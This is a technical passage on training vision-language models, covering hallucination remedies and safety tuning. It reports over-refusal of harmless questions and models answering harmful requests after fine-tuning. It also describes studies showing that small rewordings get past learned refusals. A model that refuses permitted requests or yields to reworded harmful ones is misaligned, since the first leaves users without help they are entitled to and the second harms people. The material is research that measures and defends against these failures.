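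V-GIFT adds little training time, since 10% more data lengthened a 12-hour run to about 14 hours. But training LLaVA-1.5 on the new tasks after instruction tuning, rather than during it, lowered its average score from 57.8 to 39.9 and its POPE score to 50.2, about what guessing would give. The narrow tasks had overwritten the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. RL on the same tasks at that stage avoided the drop but raised the average only to 58.0. Even with the tasks mixed in during tuning, OneVision-1.5 lost 1.3 points on MathVision, a test of mathematical reasoning.

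The other remedy is to remove questions whose answers a model can guess without the image, as Qwen3-VL's developers did for visual math problems. Their filter and V-GIFT both raise the share of examples in which using the image can lower the loss.

A long chain of reasoning can increase reliance on text again. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, two models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Both reasoning models hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark and paid less attention to visual tokens on 300 COCO samples. Answers usually contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, and almost never when it didn't.

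Fang and colleagues treat this as a causal link from reasoning to answers, but their comparison doesn't rule out that a confusing image causes errors in both. They also found that fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, after deleting the 10% of tokens that carried the least information, notably reduced hallucinations. This small change to the demonstrations added no new facts about the images.

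### Details that the student cannot see

Demonstrations can also contain more visual detail than the model can see. DOCCI, a set of photographs with long captions written by people, includes one of a monorail in Las Vegas. Its caption mentions three limousines parked under the track and the name of the Sahara hotel on a building behind it. A small VLM that works with low-resolution images may not be able to count the limousines or read the sign.

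Suppose the model cannot tell a set of photographs apart by their features, but half of the captions mention three limousines, 30% mention two and 20% mention four. SFT trains the model to copy these proportions. "Several limousines" would be a more honest answer, but none of the demonstrations use that wording, so the model learns to state a number. If it always answers "three", the most common number, it is wrong half the time.

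Much of the evidence that such training causes hallucination comes from text-only models. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions. They labeled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when they sampled repeatedly with ten different prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the amount of data fixed, and fitted test accuracy to a simple equation:

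$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

|*D*| is the number of training examples, and each *N* counts the examples of one type that the model had learned to answer. Learning known facts improved accuracy on other questions, and learning unknown ones reduced it by about as much.

The damage appeared late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. After the 5 to 10 passes through the data that gave the best validation results, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that the original model had known best, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. LLaVA was fine-tuned for only three passes, so this experiment suggests that a few unfamiliar facts in its data would matter little.

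*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had already learned about, and that it learned the new facts more slowly than it lost the old ones. Mixing old examples back into the training data only partly helped.

A model can memorize an unfamiliar fact with enough repetition, but no amount of training on the limousine caption will help it count cars in new photographs if the image features don't separate the cars. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish et al., 2024) therefore proposes KnowAda, which edits captions to suit the VLM that will train on them.

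In KnowAda, a language model first writes questions that the caption answers, such as "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?" The VLM answers each question several times, and a language model marks its answers against the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

$$d = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}$$

If *d* exceeds a chosen threshold, Google's Gemini removes the detail or makes it vaguer. In the paper's illustration, the VLM identifies the monorail in 6 out of 10 attempts and counts the limousines correctly in 4, so the difficulties are 0.4 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, Gemini keeps the monorail but removes the limousine count. The main experiments used a stricter threshold of 0.2, which would remove the monorail too, even though the VLM usually recognizes it.

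To evaluate the results, Yanuka and colleagues split each generated caption into separate claims and had three people check each claim against the image. These are the results for models trained on DOCCI images:

| Model and source of captions | False claims | Reference details covered | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, human captions | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| The same, adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
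| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemini captions | 19.3% | 65.3% | 79 |
| The same, adapted | 15.8% | 47.4% | 54 |
| PaliGemma, human captions | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| The same, adapted | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

With human captions, KnowAda halved LLaVA's rate of false claims, but the resulting captions were half as long and covered about a third fewer details. The gains in the other two comparisons could be due to chance, because they are small and the human check covered only 20 images per model.

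A control experiment casts doubt on how much it matters which details are deleted. Yanuka and colleagues repeated the procedure for LLaVA but deleted random details instead of unknown ones. By their automatic measure, 47.2% of the model's claims were false after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random deletion and 33.7% after KnowAda. Random deletion achieved nearly all of the reduction, so most of the benefit apparently came from teaching the model to write less. KnowAda did keep slightly more of the reference details (25.8% compared with 23.9%), so choosing the details had some value.

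Gekhman and colleagues' results also suggest that a strict threshold for what the model knows may be a mistake. Training only on facts the model always knew gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts it sometimes knew gave 43.6%. If vision works the same way, a developer should keep answers that mention details the model only sometimes recognizes.

### Too few examples of "no" and "I can't tell"

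One photograph in LLaVA's test set shows an open refrigerator containing strawberries and several yogurts. When Liu and colleagues asked whether there was strawberry-flavored yogurt, LLaVA answered yes, although there was none. They suggest that the model handled the image as a "bag of patches", detecting strawberries and yogurt but not how the two were related.

LLaVA's training data suggests that the model may instead have followed its usual tendency to say yes. The captions and boxes behind its training conversations list what a picture contains, and Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers. The yogurt question alone can't separate the two explanations. Asking about mango yogurt would help, because a "yes" with no mango in the picture would point to a tendency to agree.

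When 90% of the training answers are "yes", a model that ignores the images can reach an average loss of 0.33. When the answers are evenly split, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.69, so using the images can reduce the loss by about twice as much.

LRV-Instruction, the dataset behind *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), adds the missing negatives. GPT-4 wrote its misleading instructions from the region descriptions in Visual Genome, which typically cover 21 regions per image. Some instructions mention absent objects or activities, and others give a real object the wrong attributes. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists altered facts as another type. For the garage photograph, a misleading instruction might be "What is the dog beside the SUV doing?", and the demonstrated answer would be that there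 is no dog.

Negative examples teach a model a response that it can't learn from data without them. LLaVA's yes/no scores rose after its developers added VQAv2, which is consistent with this. However, Du and colleagues found many wrong answers in LRV. GPT-4 may also invent unlikely objects when writing negative examples, and a model trained on them can then learn to reject odd-sounding questions without checking the image.

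Even accurate visual data can make a model worse at recognizing that an object is absent. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a VLM on RefCOCO, a collection of phrases that refer to objects in pictures. With the ordinary next-token loss, the model's POPE accuracy fell below that of the base model. A likely reason is that every RefCOCO phrase describes something present in the picture. Adding a loss that ties image patches to the words for what they show reversed the drop.

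"I can't tell" is harder to teach than "no" because the right time to say it depends on the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this with the text-only Llama 2 7B and trivia questions. They trained three versions:

| Answers in the training data | Behavior on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
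| "I don't know" for questions unfamiliar to the model, correct answers otherwise | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | A mixture, much as on familiar questions |

Kang and colleagues attribute this to blind guessing. When a model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. It then gives those answers to unfamiliar questions at test time. In a multiple-choice experiment, they made the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question either B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C.

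This implies that a developer can't write one set of "I can't tell" answers for every VLM. A small model should say that it can't count the limousines, while a larger one should count them. KnowAda could use its questions to identify such cases and have the caption say that the model can't tell, instead of deleting the detail, but Yanuka and colleagues didn't try this. A VLM may also be able to abstain but, like LLaVA-1.5, rarely do so unless the prompt offers that option.

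RL doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" lost 3. The model learned to guess. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. Under this second scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

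### Corrections to the model's own answers

In the 40-token caption, only about a fifth of the SFT update goes to the word that names the object. When a preference pair corrects just that word, most of DPO's update goes to it, because the text before it is the same in both captions and cancels out.

RLHF-V, by Yu and colleagues, was an early method of this kind. People corrected the hallucinated segments of a VLM's answers. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), training used these corrections to decide which parts of an answer deserved credit. The main drawback of such corrections is that someone has to read each answer and compare it with the picture. Yanuka and colleagues cite another finding by Yu and colleagues, that training a weaker VLM to copy GPT-4V significantly increased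 its hallucinations, which fits the concern about details the student can't see.

Later methods often used a stronger model to correct the student's answers. The corrected answers can differ so much from the student's own that the student would almost never produce them, and researchers call such data off-policy. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, argue that DPO gets almost no useful gradient from preferred answers to which the reference model assigns near-zero probability.

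The weight in the DPO gradient starts at half of *β* for every pair, however improbable the answers are, so the gradient doesn't support the argument in that form. The difficulty is that DPO rewards a relative change. Suppose the expert's answer has a probability of *e*<sup>−80</sup> and the student's own answer *e*<sup>−40</sup>. With *β* = 0.1, raising the expert's answer to *e*<sup>−60</sup> lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The student now ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure, but its own answer is still almost 500 million times as probable as the expert's.

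OPA-DPO addresses this by running SFT before DPO. An expert revises the student's answers, and the student trains on the revisions until it could plausibly write them itself. DPO then starts from that model. Imitation is useful here because it lets DPO's comparison change what the model actually writes. Zhang and colleagues credit the method with making preference learning more effective, but it still needs the expert and adds a training stage.

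Li and colleagues dispense with the expert. After an SFT stage, IRIS has the VLM write several answers to each question and scores them with the VLM's own probabilities:

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma \max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

Here *r*<sub>image</sub> measures how much the latest round of training raised the answer's average log-probability per token when the model had the image, and *r*<sub>text</sub> measures the same increase without the image. The number *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *γ* is 1, an answer with *r*<sub>image</sub> = 0.10 and *r*<sub>text</sub> = 0.05 keeps its score of 0.10. An answer with *r*<sub>image</sub> = 0.12 and *r*<sub>text</sub> = 0.30 drops from 0.12 to −0.06, because training raised its log-probability more without the image than with it. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

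Li and colleagues report that 5,700 samples were enough to match or beat methods that used far more data on key measures of hallucination. But the score includes no independent check of an answer against the image. If the VLM consistently misreads a type of picture, it can prefer the misreading. Li and colleagues reply that training can still make progress if the preferred answer is the better one more often than not.

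Zhang and colleagues object more generally to letting a VLM in training decide which words depend on the image. The words that respond most to the picture describe what the model already perceives well. Putting extra weight on them neglects what it misses. Their method, UE-DPO, looks for these gaps with a blurred copy of the image:

$$u = z(\hat{a} \mid X_v) - z(a \mid X_v)$$

Here *z* is a logit, *a* is the word in the preferred answer and *â* is the word the model would choose from the blurred image. If *u* is positive, the model still favors *â* when given the clear image. UE-DPO puts more weight on words in the preferred answer that have a positive *u* and are little affected by the image.

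This is nearly the opposite of KnowAda, which removes the details a model can't identify. The better choice depends on why the model fails. Extra pressure should help if the image features contain the detail but the language model doesn't use it. If the features don't contain the detail, the pressure trains the model to assert something it can't see.

### Edited images as counterexamples

Ordinary DPO can also reward a model for ignoring the picture. If a pair contrasts "the banana is yellow" with "the banana is blue", a model can rank the answers correctly from its language prior. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by creating a second image for which the preference reverses.

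The pipeline starts with an image, a question, a good answer and a hallucinated one. A VLM from the Qwen family plans a small edit, often one that makes the hallucinated detail true. An image-editing model then changes only that part of the picture, and the pipeline rewrites the good answer to match the edited image. In the banana example, the edited photograph would show a blue banana in the same bowl and light. The dataset contains 19,453 samples.

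Training on both images removes the benefit of guessing. Let *d* be the difference between the implied rewards of "yellow" and "blue". A model that ignores the images has the same *d* for both, and its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\right] \;\geq\; \log 2 = 0.69$$

This is the loss at the start of DPO, so a model can lower it only by using the image. Edited images are also harder to tell apart than the images that earlier methods retrieved from a database or generated from scratch. Those often differed in style or background, which gave the model an easier way to distinguish them.

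Some earlier methods kept the answer fixed and compared its reward with the right and the wrong image. Deng and colleagues point out a flaw in this. The term *Z* in the DPO derivation depends on the image, so it no longer cancels when the images differ:

$$\beta \log \frac{Z(X_v, X_q)}{Z(X_v', X_q)} \neq 0 \quad \text{in general}$$

The IC-VCO method puts both images into one prompt and tells the model which to use, for instance "respond based on the first image". The two answers now share an input, so *Z* cancels. The method randomizes the order of the images so that the model can't learn to associate an answer with a position. Because users normally supply only one image, training also includes single-image comparisons, and an extra loss transfers to them what the model learns from the paired images.

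The algebra is right, but the images don't have to share a prompt for *Z* to cancel. *Z* also cancels in two ordinary DPO comparisons, one preferring "yellow" for the original photograph and the other preferring "blue" for the edited one. IC-VCO itself includes comparisons of this kind. The edited data may therefore matter more than the shared prompt. Deng and colleagues report that the full method performed best overall on five benchmarks and that the edited samples also improved other preference methods.

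Producing this data requires a VLM to plan each edit and an image editor to carry it out, and a failed edit reverses the preference label. The shared prompt also doubles the number of images per comparison. The pipeline produces few examples of relation errors, the kind Liu and colleagues suspected in the yogurt answer. About 55% of the samples change an attribute such as color and 41% change whether an object is present, but only 4% change a relation between objects.

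## Why imitation leaves gaps in safety

A parent photographs something from the kitchen shelf and asks a VLM, "How much of this should I give my baby?" If the picture shows puréed carrots, a helpful answer gives a portion size. If it shows adult cough medicine, the model should say not to give the baby any and suggest calling a pharmacist. The question is the same in both cases, so a model that evaluates requests by text alone can't tell them apart.

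A training set of only helpful answers doesn't teach a model which questions to decline. If every demonstration answers its question, the model can reach the lowest possible loss without ever declining, and the loss doesn't measure how it would respond to an unsafe question, such as one about misusing cough medicine.

### How helpful examples weaken refusals

The language model inside a VLM has often learned to refuse harmful requests before it receives any images. Visual instruction tuning may include no harmful requests at all, but the model's replies to them depend on the same weights as its replies to harmless ones. To a first approximation, one training step on a demonstration *y* for an input *x* changes the log-probability of a refusal *r* to a harmful request *x*<sub>u</sub> in proportion to a dot product:

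$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid x_u) \;\propto\; \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x_u) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The product is negative when the weight changes that raise the probability of the helpful answer also lower the probability of the refusal. This is likely when the two requests have a similar form, because the model then starts both replies from similar internal vectors.

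Suppose a model opens its reply with a refusal 95% of the time for a harmful request and 1% of the time for a harmless one. The logit for refusing is then 2.94 above the logit for complying in the first case and 4.60 below it in the second. If tuning shifts both gaps by 3 toward complying, the model refuses the harmful request only 49% of the time. The loss on this choice for the harmless request falls from 0.010 to 0.0005, so a developer who watches only the training loss would not notice the drop in refusals.

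In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggest two explanations for such losses. The model may forget its safety training, as it can forget other skills, or the goals of being helpful and being harmless may conflict.

### Measurements before and after tuning

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data for one pass. Alpaca and Dolly are text datasets. For the visual test, the team connected Llama-2-7B-Chat to a CLIP encoder and trained it on LLaVA's instruction data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table shows the share that received a 5:

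| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA's instruction data | 0% | 18.8% |

In both models, safety declined more in replies about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in replies about other topics. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

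Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared finished VLMs with the language models they came from, using text without images. AdvBench supplied harmful instructions. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that merely sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The team counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer:

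| Model | AdvBench, answered | XSTest unsafe, answered | XSTest safe, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, before visual training | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, flagged data removed | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |

Visual training made the model readier to answer everything. This was an improvement on the safe questions, a quarter of which Vicuna had refused.

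The last row shows a test of whether harmful training examples caused the change. Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA-1.5's training data, about 0.04% of the total. Retraining without them restored only part of the lost safety. Llama Guard may have missed some harmful examples, but in *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) filtered the data for both of LLaVA-1.5's training stages with a newer version that also checks images, and this did not reduce unsafe answers. The retrained model gave unsafe answers to 65.7% of harmful test requests, compared with 64.3% for the original. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) also reports that safety declines during visual training even when the data is safe.

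Newer text models show the same weakness. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral gave more harmful answers after training on school mathematics, movie-review sentiment or code. *SafeGene* (2026) covers five model families, including Qwen3, and four tasks. After fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 39.9% of test requests on average, and adding a reusable set of safety weights reduced this to 28.4%.

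The learning rate also affects safety. In *DataRx* (2026), three safety-trained models lost much more safety on most of seven tasks when the learning rate rose from 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone would tend to choose the less safe setting.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) measured how harmful training data affects a recent VLM, Google's Gemma3-4B. They trained it on 1,500 examples that pair photographs of faces with questions, and varied the share of answers that contained racist stereotypes. Then they asked the model 250 unrelated questions about everyday pictures. A GLM model rated three replies to each question from 0 to 100 for "misalignment", and the team kept the worst of the three ratings. The average rose from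 1.4 before training to 39.1 with 10% harmful data and 70.7 with 100%.

The 39.1 figure needs checking because the paper gives the same value and error margin for another experiment, which used only harmful data and a much smaller LoRA update. The jump to 70.7 doesn't depend on that figure. These scores are averages of worst cases, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the tables above. They show that a narrow set of bad demonstrations can affect answers about unrelated pictures, which is a different finding from the damage done by harmless data.

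### When the harm depends on the picture

Gulati and Raval's model scored 70.7 on questions with images but 41.2 on a separate set of text questions. The gap was larger with the smallest LoRA update they tried, which scored 39.1 on images and only 1.2 on text. The two sets contain different questions, so the image may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who tested this second model only on text would have seen the 1.2 and concluded that it was safe.

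Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, tested the same harmful prompts with and without their images. GPT-4o judged which replies were unsafe:

| Test set | Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.3% | 40.1% |
| SPA-VL | Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.1% | 23.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.2% | 12.1% |
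| BeaverTails-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.9% | 56.5% |
| BeaverTails-V | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Adding the image made unsafe replies more common in every case. Ji and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the two older test sets depend too little on their images, and that their own test set, BeaverTails-V, depends more on its images.

Part of the increase may arise because some questions, such as those about "this", make no sense without the picture. A model that replies that it can't see anything has given a safe answer. The table shows that text-only tests miss a great deal of unsafe behavior, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from models failing to recognize danger in a picture and how much comes from questions that can't be answered without one.

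### Teaching refusals by demonstration

The obvious repair is to put the missing cases into the training set. Safety SFT adds examples in which the demonstrated answer declines a harmful request or explains what is wrong with an image. With *D*<sub>u</sub> for these examples and *D*<sub>r</sub> for ordinary ones that preserve the model's usefulness, Chen and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

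where *γ* sets the balance between them. For SFT, both terms are the usual cross-entropy loss.

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety dataset of this kind for VLMs. Its training set has 2,000 images covering privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. For each of the 977 harmful images, GPT-4V wrote one instruction and an answer that explains the problem. For each of the 1,023 harmless images, it wrote a harmless instruction with a normal answer and a harmful instruction with a safe answer, which brings the total to about 3,000 pairs.

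The team used the data in two ways. Mixed fine-tuning added it to LLaVA-1.5's original instruction data, of which it made up 0.3%. Post-hoc fine-tuning started from the finished model and used VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, which took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original | Mixed | Post-hoc | VLGuard data alone |
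|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions about harmless images, answered | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Harmful images, answered | 72.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| XSTest unsafe questions, answered | 26.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| XSTest safe questions, answered | 91.2% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 41.6% |

Training on three thousand demonstrations nearly eliminated harmful answers on VLGuard's own test. When Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a smaller training set, the model still declined every harmful privacy image in the test, so its refusals generalized to a kind of harm missing from the training data.

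The model remained about as helpful after mixed tuning. On harmless requests, the original model's answers beat GPT-4V's in 18.8% of comparisons, and the mixed version's did so in 20.8%. Three people also compared replies from before and after mixed tuning, using only 30 harmless and 30 harmful requests. They chose each model's replies equally often for harmless requests and preferred the tuned model's replies about 95% of the time for harmful ones.

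The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests, known as over-refusal. Without ordinary examples in the mixture, the model refused more than half of the safe XSTest questions. Its average on standard vision benchmarks barely changed (61.6, compared with 61.4 for the original) because those benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous. Adding 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples worked about as well as adding LLaVA's, so the ordinary examples evidently don't need images.

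The safety examples need to include images. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing set of text-only refusals and kept the 5,000 LLaVA examples. The model then refused every plain AdvBench instruction, but it still answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions about harmless images and 56.6% of the requests with harmful images.

### What the model may have learned instead

VLGuard's results are consistent with either a model that recognizes harm or one that has learned which wordings usually come before a refusal. The test requests came from the same procedure as the training requests, so both kinds of model would score well.

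Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They found that some opening words occur mostly in VLGuard's harmless requests and others mostly or only in its harmful ones, even though these words have little to do with the content of the requests.

A model can lower its loss by relying on such a cue. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common and the opening gives the right label 90% of the time, a model that uses only the opening, without any information about the image or the subject of the request, can cut its average loss on the choice between answering and declining from 0.69 to 0.33.

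To test this, the team made small changes to the wording of requests while keeping their meaning. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test set, including two "unlearning" methods that the team proposes as a remedy:

| Training | Harmful requests answered, original wording | Reworded | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
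| Mixed SFT | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Post-hoc SFT | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Rewordings without the suspected cues had little effect on the SFT models, which is good evidence that the cues mattered. Adding noise, blur or color changes to the pictures did not remove the problem.

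The figures for reworded harmful requests are somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of each request and counted a failure if any of them produced an unsafe answer. With a single version, the failure rate for mixed SFT was 24.7%. Their judge, a Qwen model, was also told to decide whether a reply was detailed and relevant. Every relevant reply that wasn't a refusal counted as unsafe, so a reply that discussed the subject responsibly could count as a failure.

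The refusals of harmless requests are harder to dismiss, since they involved only one rewording and needed no judgment of harm. VLGuard's low over-refusal rate also did not carry over to another dataset, SPA-VL. The mixed-SFT model refused 68.7% of SPA-VL's harmless questions in their original wording, compared with 14.7% for the model without safety training. It still answered 14.3% of the harmful ones.

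"Safety mirage" is nonetheless a strong term, because the demonstrations taught the model some real safety behavior along with the shortcut. Even with rewording, the model answered far fewer harmful requests after SFT than before, 55.0% compared with 90.3%.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

Chen and colleagues' remedy drops the demonstrated refusals. RMU, the more effective of the two methods, scrambles the model's internal vectors for harmful material:

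$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert^2\right]$$

*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the output of some of the model's layers for a harmful input, *v* is a random vector and *c* sets its scale. Training pulls the output for every harmful input towards this scaled random vector, while a second loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary examples close to the original. NPO resembles DPO with only the rejected half of each pair, so it pushes the model away from its earlier behavior on harmful requests without giving it a better answer to imitate.

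Both methods cost one or two points on standard benchmarks. RMU lowered the VQAv2 score from 78.5 to 77.0, for example.

The larger drawback is that users often receive irrelevant text instead of a refusal. For harmful requests in their original wording, 94.0% of the RMU model's replies were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals. NPO's replies were divided about evenly between the two, while the SFT model refused almost every time. An irrelevant reply reveals nothing dangerous, but it also doesn't warn the parent with the cough medicine.

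Unlearning still requires someone to sort the training requests into harmful and harmless, although the team calls it "label-free" because it needs no demonstrated refusals. The telltale wording still differs between the two groups, so a model could learn to scramble its vectors in response to that wording. The smaller rise after rewording suggests that the unlearned model relied on the wording much less than the SFT models did, but doesn't rule out some reliance.

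### Scoring answers for both help and harm

A test that counts only harm gives a refusal and a useful safe answer the same score, but preference data can distinguish them. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 100,788 preference pairs, with answers from 12 models. GPT-4V picked the better answer in each pair, judging harmlessness and helpfulness together.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 90,000 samples with DPO or PPO, a common RL algorithm that uses a reward model. With 30,000 samples, both methods reduced unsafe answers on the team's 265-question harm test from 44.2% to zero, though the true rate could still be about 1%. Helpfulness also improved as the data grew. DPO's score on a general helpfulness test rose from 51.0 with 100 samples to 70.0 with 90,000.

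The rejected answers affected how safe the trained model was. In DPO runs of about 10,000 samples, training on pairs from only the three safest models left an average of 9.7% of answers unsafe on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 2.5% for pairs from all 12 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has trouble learning to avoid bad answers if its data contains few of them.

This training did not avoid the shortcut. Chen and colleagues tested the PPO version trained on 30,000 samples. One small rewording raised its rate of unsafe answers from about 12% to nearly 30%, and repeated attempts raised it above 60%. Refusals of harmless questions rose from about 39% to 79% after one rewording. The 12% before rewording conflicts with the zero reported by Zhang and colleagues, probably because the judges differed, since they used a classifier trained to detect harm.

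One reason for the failure may be that SPA-VL combines helpfulness and safety in a single preference. If a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, the pair doesn't show whether a more informative reply would have been equally safe. Ji and colleagues instead collected separate preferences for each criterion for Safe RLHF-V. On their safety scale of −3 to 3, a bare refusal gets 0 or 1, while a reply that adds warnings and guidance can get 2 or 3.

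They trained a reward model *R* on the helpfulness preferences and a cost model *C* on the safety preferences, with a positive cost for unsafe answers. RL then maximizes the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. The algorithm does this by maximizing *R* − *λC* and adjusting *λ* as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b),\; 0,\; \nu_{\max}\big)$$

*J*<sub>C</sub> is the model's average cost, *b* is the limit on it and *α* is the step size. *λ* grows when the model is too unsafe, which gives harm more weight, and shrinks when the cost falls below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. The ceiling *ν*<sub>max</sub> is there because training sometimes collapsed without it.

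Some invented scores for the cough medicine show the effect:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Total, *λ* = 0 | Total, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Says not to give any and to call a pharmacist | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Once *λ* exceeds 0.25, the warning has the highest total, and the bare refusal never does.

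Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, so 50% means no change. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with Safe RLHF-V, which balances safety and helpfulness, won 57.9% of comparisons on safety and 77.0% on helpfulness. When trained with DPO on helpfulness alone, it won only 23.5% on safety. With PPO on safety alone, it won 95.7% on safety, so Safe RLHF-V gave up a good deal of safety on this test to gain helpfulness. For Qwen2-VL-7B, Safe RLHF-V's win rates were 68.9% on safety and 72.0% on helpfulness.

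A win rate doesn't measure how often the model causes harm, because the safer of two answers can still be unsafe. The limit also applies to the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. Even after training on 30,000 preferences, the cost model got about one in ten answers wrong when classifying them as safe or unsafe.

Separate scores remove the incentive to refuse everything, but the model can still decide when to refuse based on wording. The main experiments with Safe RLHF-V didn't include small rewordings, so how well the method resists this shortcut is unknown.

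The choice of training pairs may matter more than the loss. VLGuard pairs each harmless image with both a harmless and a harmful instruction, which forces the model to use the text. The parent's question needs the reverse, with one sentence paired with two images that call for different replies. A model that ignored the images could then do no better than chance, as with the yellow and blue bananas. VLGuard, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V were all built by writing requests for existing images, which doesn't produce such pairs.

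## When demonstrations suffice and when the model needs feedback on its own answers

SFT uses teacher forcing, so during training a VLM always continues the demonstration's words, but in use it has to continue its own. If it has written "bus" for the SUV in the garage photograph, it may go on to describe the passengers. Its training data has no examples of what to write after that mistake.

This mismatch does little harm in a one-line answer, but it matters much more when a model operates a robot or navigates a city, because each action also changes the images the model receives next.

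### How small errors add up

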